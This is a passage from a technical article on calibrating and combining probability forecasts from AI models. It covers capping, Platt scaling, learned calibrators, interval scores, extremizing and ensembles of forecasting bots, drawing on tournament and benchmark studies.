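If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 1% gains about 2 points. But if the true chance is 3%, that forecaster loses an average of 1.3 points per question, which is about equal to the Pros' lead over the bots in spring 2026.

A badly mistaken 1% forecast loses far more points. If a rival said 20% and the event happens, the forecaster who said 1% loses 300 points. If it doesn't happen, that forecaster gains only 21, so one miss cancels the gains from 14 successes.

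Under a logarithmic score, a forecast of exactly 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, yet some models often give such forecasts. In Fezzi's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the constant forecast's 0.193. Fezzi ran the same prompt six times on 150 of the trials, and for 21% of them the model's answer switched between 0 and 100, so those answers didn't reflect certainty.

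### Capping extreme probabilities

Some bot makers guard against such mistakes by capping forecasts, for example by raising any below 2% to 2% and lowering any above 98% to 98%. If an event has a 0.1% chance, raising the forecast from 0.1% to 2% lowers the expected score by about 1.6 points on the log scale. But if the bot has misread the question and the true chance is 50%, the same change raises the expected score by about 149 points. The cap therefore improves the average score on the bot's 0.1% forecasts if more than about one in 90 of them is a mistake of that kind.

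Evidence from tournaments is mixed. Among prize winners in the fall 2025 Metaculus survey of bot makers, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with tournament score, the strongest of any practice. The spring 2026 survey found no relationship, with a correlation of −0.03 across 41 bots. Explicitly estimating base rates, which had also looked promising in the fall, had a correlation of 0.02 in the spring.

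The fall comparison covered only winners, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. The fall correlation may also have been luck, and none of the 33 features in the spring survey was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both surveys relate capping to accuracy, not calibration. A cap probably helps more if a bot often misreads questions.

### Multiple-choice questions

The probabilities in a multiple-choice forecast should add up to 100%. They often don't when a model judges each option separately, and a bias too small to notice on one option can become obvious in the total. If a forecaster is three percentage points too high on each of ten ranges, the total is 130%. Dividing each probability by the total fixes the sum but doesn't correct errors in the options' relative sizes.

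Combining forecasts can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If three forecasters each give 80% to a different option and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every option is 10%, for a total of 30%. Metaculus rescales its medians to add up to 100%.

Even a forecaster with no bias towards any particular option tends to overrate its favorite, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. Suppose four options each have a true chance of 25%, but random errors lead the forecaster to give 40% to one and 20% to each of the others. Over many such questions, the favorite will win only 25% of the time. In FutureSim, at most 55% of the answers to which GPT-5.5 gave a probability of 50% or more were right, which fits this pattern. Evidence from live multiple-choice questions is limited, as the spring 2026 comparison with Pros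 included only nine.

### Numeric ranges

*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) was an early attempt to compare formats. Its benchmark, FOReCAst, divides 2,256 Metaculus questions into yes-or-no questions, dates and quantities. It is mainly of historical interest. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, none answered more than 26 date questions, and their errors on those were close to the maximum. Yuan and colleagues judged calibration by closeness to the Metaculus crowd rather than by outcomes, as they did in their study of updating.

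Interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, is a more direct test for numeric questions. It should be about 90% for 90% intervals. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numeric questions generated from news published between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search an archive of older articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.6%. Outcomes fell outside the ranges two to four times as often as they should have, a gap too large to be due to chance with 1,000 questions.

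The archive ended in August 2025, so models may have treated old figures as current. On the other hand, some questions barely required forecasting. One asked how many deaths would be confirmed by October from an air crash in June. Such questions probably raised coverage.

Coverage alone rewards absurdly wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also use an interval score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \text{width} + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance of the outcome outside the range}$$

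For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 20 to the score, where lower is better. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 for the extra width but removes 20 if the outcome lies well above the range. Raising it therefore improves the expected score until the chance of an outcome above the range falls to 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so a forecaster does best by reporting the range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the score to logarithms so that questions about billions don't outweigh questions about percentages. By this measure GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges that still contained only 68% of outcomes.

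Asking for a 90% interval improved coverage, which fell to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 67.0% for Opus 4.6 when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level. Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions where the model searched once to 65% where it searched five times, probably because harder questions prompted more searches.

Qin and Andriushchenko report that coverage also fell for large quantities, from above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it was above 100,000. However, they grouped questions by the actual answer, which nobody knew in advance. Unexpectedly high answers are more likely to land in the top group and to fall outside the predicted range, so some of the decline could be an artifact of this grouping.

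More reasoning did not consistently improve coverage. Going from low to high effort, without search, raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 63% to 65%, but lowered GPT-5.1's from 77% to 76%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that higher effort widened models' ranges without significantly improving coverage. The models' 95% intervals, on questions that included health statistics, contained the answer only 9–44% of the time. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues found average coverage of 65% for 99% intervals on rough estimation problems, which test knowledge of existing quantities rather than forecasting.

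Comparable human figures are harder to find. Qin and Andriushchenko didn't put their questions to people, and Metaculus compares bots with Pros on numeric questions by log score, not coverage. People also often give ranges that are too narrow, so coverage below 90% doesn't by itself make a model worse than a human forecaster.

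## Experiments in correcting miscalibrated forecasts

If a forecaster keeps making the same kind of error, a formula fitted to past forecasts can correct new ones. This is recalibration, and its most common form is Platt scaling:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

An evaluator finds the $a$ and $b$ that would have given past forecasts the best log score, freezes them, and applies them to questions that haven't resolved. (Extremizing with a fixed formula, as Bridgewater's system does, is the special case where $a = 0$ and $b$ is above 1.)

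Take the forecaster from the earlier worked example, whose 20% forecasts came true 10% of the time and whose 80% forecasts came true 70% of the time. The correction has to move log-odds of −1.39 to −2.20 and log-odds of 1.39 to 0.85, so

$$b = \frac{0.85 + 2.20}{1.39 + 1.39} \approx 1.10, \qquad a = \frac{0.85 - 2.20}{2} \approx -0.67$$

A new forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.41. The formula turns this into about −0.22, which is a probability of roughly 44%.

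The correction improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15 if the next 100 forecasts miss in the same way, but worsens it from 0.16 to 0.17 if the forecaster has since become calibrated. The fit is also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.2 for $b$ and 0.3 for $a$ when each group has 50 events. The lean towards yes is therefore probably real, but the slope could easily be 1.

As long as $b$ is positive, the higher of two forecasts stays higher after the correction. Calibration can therefore change a lot while the ranking of the questions, and so the AUROC, stays the same. For example, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), models read up to 16 experimental results and estimated the chance that another, unseen experiment had supported a biological hypothesis. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Platt scaling cut a smoothed version of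 ECE from 0.260 to 0.024 and improved the Brier score from 0.288, which is worse than always forecasting 50%, to 0.206. The AUROC changed from 0.737 to 0.736, and only because each half of the questions got a correction fitted on the other half.

### Gains on tournament and benchmark questions

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bot forecasts from its tournaments in the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Wilson and Bash report that the first of these tournaments had 424 questions and 34 bot makers.

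Brier scores measure accuracy, but a correction that preserves the ranking of the forecasts can improve them only by improving calibration. A gain of 0.016 means that the bots' forecasts typically missed the observed frequencies by at least 13 percentage points, since 0.13² is about 0.016. Scoring a correction on the same forecasts used to fit it would inflate the gain, but only by about 0.001 with two parameters and 300 questions.

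Later systems may gain less from correction. Murphy tested corrections on 400 ForecastBench questions, half market and half dataset, from two rounds in October and November 2025. Some questions appeared in both rounds, so 355 were distinct. Because dataset questions resolve at several horizons, they produced 791 outcomes in total. The forecasting system searched the web, updated a written summary of the evidence after each step, and combined five independent attempts at each question.

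The questions came from nine sources, such as Polymarket and the economic database DBnomics. Besides ordinary Platt scaling, Murphy tried a version with an extra offset $\delta_s$ for each source $s$:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p) + \delta_s$$

Nine free offsets could easily fit noise, so the fitting procedure minimizes the log loss plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_s \delta_s^2$, with $\lambda$ set to 1. If the log loss is summed over forecasts, the best offset for a source with $n_s$ forecasts satisfies

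$$\text{average corrected forecast} - \text{observed frequency} = -\frac{2\lambda\,\delta_s}{n_s}$$

The right-hand side is the error that the penalty leaves uncorrected, and it is smaller for sources with more forecasts. Suppose $a = 0$, $b = 1$, and events from one source that were forecast at 70% happen 55% of the time. The correction lowers 70% to about 60% with 20 forecasts and to about 56% with 200.

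Murphy found no statistically clear improvement in the overall Brier Index with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary runs with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 showed small gains. Ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 index points when the model saw market prices and 1.48 when it didn't, and the version with offsets added 0.98 and 1.80. Market prices already bring a forecast close to a sensible probability, which leaves less to correct. At the scores in these tests, one index point equals about 0.006 on the Brier scale, so even the largest gain was smaller than Metaculus's on yes-or-no questions.

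The correction for each forecast was fitted on all the other forecasts, which could include the same question at another horizon or date. This overlap made the test lenient, so the lack of a gain for Gemini is more convincing.

The offsets may also have been the wrong kind of correction. Murphy reports overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on DBnomics questions. An offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, but correcting overconfidence requires moving high forecasts down and low ones up. That takes a separate slope for each source, which requires more data to estimate. In the main comparison, the DBnomics forecasts also came from a simple statistical tool rather than the language model, so the difference between the two sources may partly reflect the difference in forecasting methods.

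### A correction that reads the question

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every 70% forecast, whether it concerns an election or a product launch. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* introduced the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which can vary the correction by question. It is a small language model, with about one billion parameters, that takes the question and another model's forecast as input. It outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

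The calibrator can't learn the spread of its distributions from outcomes alone. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so they get the same log score whatever happens, but the second is much wider. The calibrator therefore also learns from human forecasts. On Metaculus questions, it learns to match the spread of individual users' probabilities. Polymarket has no equivalent, so training uses the spread of prices over time, which measures how much the market moved rather than how much people disagreed.

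*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The questions exclude sports, weather and cryptocurrency.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, uncorrected | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.723 | 0.742 |
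| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.655 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.661 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.050 | 0.633 | 0.673 |

The higher AUROCs mean that the calibrator changed which events were rated more likely than others, as well as correcting the probabilities, so it is in effect a second forecaster. Given only the question, with no forecast to correct, it still had an AUROC of 0.650 and a Brier score of 0.140, which is better than the 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts.

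The human forecasts improved the ranking for all four models, compared with training on outcomes alone. They improved ECE for only two, and the differences in ECE were mostly within the variation between training runs.

Part of the comparison with Platt scaling is unfair, because this version of Platt scaling uses the probability itself where the standard formula uses its log-odds. As a result, no choice of $a$ and $b$ can keep all of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities the same. For example, if the formula leaves 20% and 80% unchanged, it turns 99% into 91%.

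### Training models on resolved questions

Developers can also train the forecasting model itself, rewarding it with a proper score on questions with known answers. Unlike Platt scaling, this can improve discrimination as well as calibration. The table gives results for three such models. OpenForecaster-8B and Future-as-a-label-32B were evaluated on the same test as the calibrator above, and Ibis0 is the model that Igoe and colleagues trained on their biology questions.

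| Trained model | Starting model | Reward | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster-8B | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy and Brier score | 0.164 → 0.084 | 0.185 → 0.157 | 0.633 → 0.663 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | Qwen3-32B | Log score | 0.111 → 0.046 | 0.158 → 0.137 | 0.661 → 0.677 |
| Ibis0, answering directly | Qwen3-30B | Brier score | 0.310 → 0.032 | 0.334 → 0.193 | 0.661 → 0.773 |
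| Ibis0, reasoning first | Qwen3-30B | Brier score | 0.270 → 0.033 | 0.297 → 0.207 | 0.704 → 0.733 |

The table uses ECE as the calibration error for the first two models and smoothed ECE for Ibis0, so it is better for comparing each model with its starting point than for comparing models with each other.

Before training, reasoning made Qwen3-30B's answers somewhat better calibrated. After training, reasoning made no difference to calibration, and the version that answered directly had better discrimination.

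If the aim is only calibration, training may take far more data than necessary. Ibis0 learned from 32,000 examples in each of three areas of biology. Platt scaling, fitted on about 1,000 answers per area, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a calibration error of 0.024, slightly below Ibis0's uncorrected 0.032. Ibis0 kept its advantage in discrimination, which Platt scaling can't improve.

A model can be well calibrated on its final answers and still revise its forecasts poorly along the way. Igoe and colleagues revealed the experimental results one at a time and compared each change in log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means the revisions were the right size, and a smaller slope means they were too large. Ibis0 had a slope of 0.89 when answering directly, up from 0.13 before training. Another version, which outputs a number without writing any text, had the best Brier score,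 at 0.177, but a slope of 0.41, so its revisions were more than twice as large as they should have been.

### Whether corrections carry over to new subjects

A correction is most useful on questions unlike the ones used to fit it, because nobody has past results for those questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* tested such transfer by applying the corrections fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 Kalshi questions. The table gives the ECE for each approach.

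| Starting model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | Model trained on resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.059 | 0.159 (Future-as-a-label-32B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.061 | 0.093 (OpenForecaster-8B) |

Platt scaling made both models' calibration worse. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can fit any rising curve, did just as badly, so the unusual version of the Platt formula can't be the main cause. Training was no more reliable, since Future-as-a-label-32B had less than half its starting model's ECE on the original test but a much higher one on Kalshi.

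A difference in base rates probably explains much of this. On the original test, the corrected Qwen models' forecasts were on the right side of 50% for about 83% of questions. With an AUROC of only 0.63–0.66, that is possible only if most questions resolved the same way, presumably no. On Kalshi, the same models had similar AUROCs but were right about 60% of the time, so the split between yes and no must have been much more even. A correction fitted to questions where few events happened would have pushed the Kalshi forecasts too low. If so, adjusting the intercept for the new base rate would remove much of the error, but a forecaster rarely knows the base rate of a new set of questions in advance.

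Igoe and colleagues got a more encouraging result when the base rate stayed the same. They trained the number-only version of Ibis0 on two of three areas of biology and tested it on the third. In the table, lower reliability scores and higher resolution scores are better.

| Area left out of training | Reliability: untrained, trained on the other two, trained on all three | Resolution: untrained, trained on the other two, trained on all three | Brier score, trained on the other two |
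|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on gene activity | 0.128, 0.021, 0.004 | 0.015, 0.018, 0.047 | 0.254 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.085, 0.035, 0.008 | 0.049, 0.049, 0.086 | 0.234 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.116, 0.055, 0.011 | 0.012, 0.005, 0.105 | 0.299 |

Training on two of the three areas produced 58–86% of the calibration gain in the third that training on all three produced, but essentially none of the gain in discrimination. The model had learned roughly how high its probabilities should be, but not which hypotheses in an unfamiliar area were more likely to be true.

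Even the calibration result is weaker than those percentages suggest. Reliability terms of 0.021 to 0.055 correspond to typical gaps of 15 to 23 percentage points between forecast and observed frequency. In two of the three areas, the model was still less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%.

Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's design may also explain much of the transfer. Exactly half the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model that learned to center its probabilities on 50% would look better calibrated everywhere. In the underlying data for two of the areas, only about one result in ten is positive. The untrained models' probabilities were generally too low for the balanced questions. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but the probabilities may have been low partly because most hypotheses fail in practice. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly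 improved their calibration but worsened their discrimination. A fairer test of transfer would use a new area with a different base rate, as in the case where the Kalshi corrections failed.

### When the fitted slope falls to zero

If the fitted slope $b$ is zero, Platt scaling gives every question the base rate of the past questions, so the corrected forecasts lose all discrimination. This can happen when past forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, or when the best-fitting slope would be negative but the fitting procedure is restricted to nonnegative slopes.

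Mohanty (2026), in *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, describes a partial version of this failure. Each day a language model read up to 25 headlines and scored the importance of the news for US stocks from 0 to 100. The study tested whether this score improved forecasts of the next day's risk for two stock funds. For the chance of an unusually large price move, the formula was

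$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{options}}) + a + b\,z$$

where $p_{\text{options}}$ is the probability implied by option prices and $z$ is the rescaled news score. A similar formula forecast the size of the squared return. Mohanty fitted both formulas for both funds on 250 trading days in 2022, requiring $b$ to be zero or positive on the assumption that important news shouldn't lower risk.

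All four weights came out at exactly zero, so the news score no longer affected the forecasts. They still had some use because they kept the information from option prices. Mohanty had already paid to collect 856 scores for later days, none of which could change a forecast.

When Mohanty allowed negative weights, all four turned negative. Option prices may already have absorbed the day's news by the close, so that important news meant less risk the next day than those prices implied. The negative weights didn't help either, since none of the four forecasts became more accurate on the later data. (The study measured accuracy, not calibration.)

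Mohanty recommends fitting the formula first, varying the input, and collecting more data only if the forecast changes enough to matter. A similar check works for Platt scaling. With a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of zero, forecasts of 10% and 90% become about 45% and 55%, so the adjusted forecasts barely depend on the originals.

### When one correction helps some questions and harms others

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability to each of 300 political questions, of which 70% resolve yes, and to each of 100 economic questions, of which 90% resolve yes. Overall, 75% resolve yes, so a single correction for both types lowers every forecast to 75%.

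| Questions | Squared calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 300 political | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| 100 economic | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| All 400 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |

The correction improves the overall score, so an evaluator who looks only at that score will adopt it, even though it more than doubles the error on economic questions.

More generally, if a correction moves a forecast by $c$ and the group's true frequency differs from the original forecast by $g$, the expected Brier score changes by

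$$(c - g)^2 - g^2 = c^2 - 2cg$$

The correction therefore helps a group only if the group's error is in the same direction as the shift and more than half the size of the shift, and it always miscalibrates groups that were already calibrated.

Real differences between groups can easily be large enough for this to matter. Using Le's slopes, a 90-cent price on Kalshi implies a probability of about 98% for a political contract in the week before closing, but only 82% for a weather contract in its last hour. A correction fitted to the political prices would raise the error on the weather contract from 8 points to 16.

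Separate corrections avoid this, but each needs enough past questions to estimate its intercept and slope. For a small group, an evaluator can compare the shared correction with no correction on held-out questions. If the comparison is inconclusive, applying part of the shift limits the possible harm. For example, moving a calibrated group's forecasts half as far does a quarter of the harm.

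## Experiments in combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts usually improves accuracy, but the average of well-calibrated forecasts can be underconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that if calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, a weighted average of their probabilities is not calibrated. The average stays too close to the base rate, which is 50% when half the events happen.

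Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two calibrated forecasters study each event. They always say either 70% or 30%, and their evidence is independent: once the outcome is known, one forecaster's answer is no help in guessing the other's. When both say 70%, the average is 70%, but each has a separate reason to expect the event. Each reason multiplies the odds by 7/3, so starting from even odds, the probability should be

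$$\frac{(7/3)^2}{1 + (7/3)^2} = \frac{49}{58} \approx 84\%$$

If both forecasters had read the same evidence, the second forecast would add no information, and the right combined forecast would be 70%. The table gives the expected Brier scores, assuming a combined forecast of 50% whenever the two disagree.

| Forecast | Brier score, independent evidence | Brier score, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
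| One forecaster alone | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Average of the two | 0.193 | 0.210 |
| 84% when both say 70%, 16% when both say 30% | 0.181 | 0.231 |

The disagreement that makes an average more accurate also makes it underconfident. For any set of forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar{p}$,

$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The last term measures disagreement. Call its average over all questions $D$. The average forecast's Brier score is better than the forecasters' typical score by exactly $D$. If each forecaster is calibrated, the best straight-line correction then multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by

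$$1 + \frac{D}{\text{Var}(\bar{p})}$$

In the example, $D$ is 0.0168 and the variance of the average is 0.0232. The factor is 1.72, which moves 70% to 84%.

### Means, medians and extremizing

The mean adds the probabilities and divides by their number, and the median takes the middle one. The log-odds average is

$$\text{logit}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{logit}(p_i)$$

Extremizing multiplies the average of the log-odds by a number $d$ greater than 1. For forecasts of 50%, 60% and 95%, the median is 60%, the mean is 68%, and averaging the log-odds gives 75%. Extremizing with $d = \sqrt{3}$ raises that 75% to 87%. The log-odds average is the most sensitive of the three to near-certain forecasts, and a single forecast of exactly 0% can make it 0%.

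The right $d$ depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In the example with two forecasters, it is 2 if their evidence is independent and 1 if it is identical. A value that works for one subject could therefore be wrong for another where the forecasters all read the same few news reports.

Extremizing also assumes that forecasters started from 50%. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 10%, and independent evidence leads each of them to say 30%. The correct combination is

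$$\text{logit}(\hat{p}) = \text{logit}(0.1) + 2\,[\text{logit}(0.3) - \text{logit}(0.1)]$$

or about 62%. Extremizing with $d = 2$ would instead lower 30% to 16%. Both forecasters had found reasons to think a rare event more likely than usual, and the formula would treat their answers as evidence against it.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the average forecast of a human crowd should be extremized, or moved away from 50%. First, different people hold different pieces of information, so their average is less confident than their combined information would justify. Second, probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. A forecast that should be 97% can be too high by at most three points but too low by many more, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a model in which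 one parameter sets how strongly to extremize, and later work by Satopää and colleagues linked the right amount to the diversity of the forecasters' information.

The human forecasts on ForecastBench fit this account. In results from Alur and colleagues, the public's median had a Brier score 0.014 better than its mean, while the superforecasters' median was only 0.001 better. Random errors near the ends of the scale would produce this pattern if the public made more of them. The superforecasters' median was still too cautious and would have scored best with $d = 1.72$, which turns 70% into 81%. That value was chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that an extremized AI forecast has an unfair advantage over an uncorrected human median.

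### How much evidence AI forecasts share

AI models learn from overlapping training data and often use the same news, so their forecasts should need less extremizing than those of people with separate sources. However, the overlap is hard to measure. Spiro calculated the correlation between models' errors, defined as forecast minus outcome, on 568 Metaculus questions. It was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1–0.3 among people and concludes that consulting all three models is barely better than consulting one.

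The correlations don't support that conclusion. Forecasters' errors on a question are all measured against the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even when the forecasters share no evidence. The two forecasters in the 70% example have independent evidence, yet the correlation between their errors is 0.84. A better test would measure the correlation between the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the example, that correlation is zero in both groups.

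*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compares several pairs of models, none of them language models, on the same forecasts of US COVID-19 cases. Within some families of models, correlations were often above 0.95, while correlations between families were much weaker or even negative. Adding another model from the same family would have contributed little to a combined forecast.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the shared outcome by measuring how far apart the models' probabilities are. The study tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's Q2 2025 tournament. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting differed more from the others.

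The researchers then scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Replacing Grok with the best alternative lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a log scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100, although Grok was third best alone. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

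These results measure accuracy, not calibration. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, also used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. A model can differ from the others because it is wrong more often, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to include it.

Averaging can't remove an error that every forecaster makes. Spiro doesn't report error correlations by subject, but does report that the three models' forecasts were on average 25 percentage points too high on technology, 17 on society, 12 on health, 8 on economics and 7 on geopolitics. Extremizing would make some of these errors worse. For example, it would raise a 65% technology forecast that should be lowered.

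Adding human forecasts might not have helped either. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were also too high, by 25 points on technology and 7 on geopolitics. But only 16 of those questions were about technology, and the models and the crowd answered many of the same questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have made both appear to forecast too high.

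### Repeated runs and a supervisor

Repeated runs of one model share its training and most of its tendencies, so averaging them mainly removes random variation, such as that caused by a search that missed an important article. If runs vary independently around the model's typical forecast, averaging five removes 80% of the variance and averaging ten removes 90%, so further runs soon add little. Alur and colleagues found that accuracy improved a lot from one run to five but only slightly from five to 15.

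They also compared several ways of combining ten runs of their system, AIA Forecaster, on ForecastBench.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run (two estimates) | 0.1182, 0.1199 |
| A language model picks the best run | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads all ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A supervising model searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

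A language model that only read the other forecasts did worse than simple arithmetic. Alur and colleagues found that such models gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor, which could check disputed facts, beat the average by only 0.0015.

Extremizing helped more, lowering the average's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 with $d$ fixed at $\sqrt{3}$. Fitting $d$ on an older set of questions gave a smaller improvement, to 0.1104. Alur and colleagues also report 0.1076 for the full system, so it isn't clear how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts are extremized.

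Averaging alone probably can't explain why AIA Forecaster needed so much correction. The gain from averaging implies that runs typically differed from their mean by 6 to 8 percentage points. If the single runs had been calibrated and the averages had a standard deviation of 30 points, the best straight-line correction would have moved a 70% forecast only to about 71%. The best-fitting $d$ for AIA Forecaster was 2.27, which moves 70% to 87%. Most of the underconfidence must already have been present in the single runs, as Alur and colleagues suspected when they attributed it to models' tendency to hedge.

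The benefit of discussion between models may also depend on how different the models are. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. The study didn't measure whether the different models made different errors, so the reason for this result remains uncertain.

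### Bot teams and pairs of weaker models

Metaculus's tournaments show that a larger team can be much less accurate. In summer 2026, the top ten bots nearly tied with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. This score means that the team typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros did.

In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 on its own. Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though the results were too noisy to show which size was best. Larger teams scored worse, with the decline leveling off at around 50 bots. The added bots were weaker, and many were near copies of other bots. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots, mostly with the same prompt and different models.

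The median forecast of many cautious or poorly informed bots may also be underconfident. Metaculus reports only accuracy for these teams, but extremizing the full team's forecasts with $d$ fitted on earlier questions would help show whether poor calibration was the main problem. If the score stayed near −12, poor discrimination would be the more likely cause.

Most winning bots combine several forecasts and then recalibrate the result, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. One open-source bot, which finished 11th in spring, includes Grok because its forecasts differ from those of other models.

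Even a small group of forecasters can be effective when their forecasts are weighted using past results. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models could match a stronger one on ForecastBench. They divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, found the most accurate in each, and tested 1,121 pairs of the others. They fitted the weights on about half the questions and tested the pairs on the rest.

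| Method | Pairs at least as accurate as the best single model (Brier score) | Pairs at least as well calibrated as that model (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6% | — |
| Log-odds average | 5% | 28% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 7% | 26% |
| Linear, fitted weights | 28% | 69% |

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one linear pair matched or beat the best model. This measure favors pairs because Peng and colleagues picked the best pair after seeing the test results. The 28% success rate across all pairs better indicates what to expect from a pair chosen beforehand. Using three to five models instead of two made little difference.

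The linear method's advantage in calibration may come from its weights, which don't have to add up to one. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 would turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%, which would correct a bias towards yes. The log-odds method leaves two forecasts of 50% at 50% whatever the weights, so it can't make that correction. Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating individual models could not generally explain the gains in accuracy, but part of the improvement in ECE could still come from correcting a bias the models share.

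The results also differed by subject. The linear method worked especially well in finance, where 98% of pairs were at least as well calibrated as the most accurate single model. That model's Brier score was between 0.210 and 0.247 in the finance groups, compared with 0.075 to 0.111 in politics. A score close to 0.25 leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the combined forecasts in finance weren't necessarily good.

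### When an AI forecast improves another forecast

A less accurate forecast can still improve a better one if its disagreements point in the right direction. Let $g$ be an existing forecast, such as a market price, and $f$ a model's forecast. The weight on the model that gives the best Brier score is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{average of }(f-g)(y-g)}{\text{average of }(f-g)^2}$$

Suppose a market assigns 60% to every event in a set. A model assigns 70% to half of them, of which 62% happen, and 50% to the other half, of which 58% happen. The model's Brier score is 0.246, worse than the market's 0.240. But moving the market price a fifth of the way towards the model's forecast ($\lambda = 0.2$) gives 62% and 58%, which are perfectly calibrated and score 0.2396, better than either alone.

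Alur and colleagues found that combining AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices improved accuracy on 322 heavily traded prediction markets, with forecasts at five dates for each. AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111. A combination that gave AIA Forecaster about a third of the weight scored 0.106. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, where AIA Forecaster was already more accurate than the market, adding the market price made its score slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.079.

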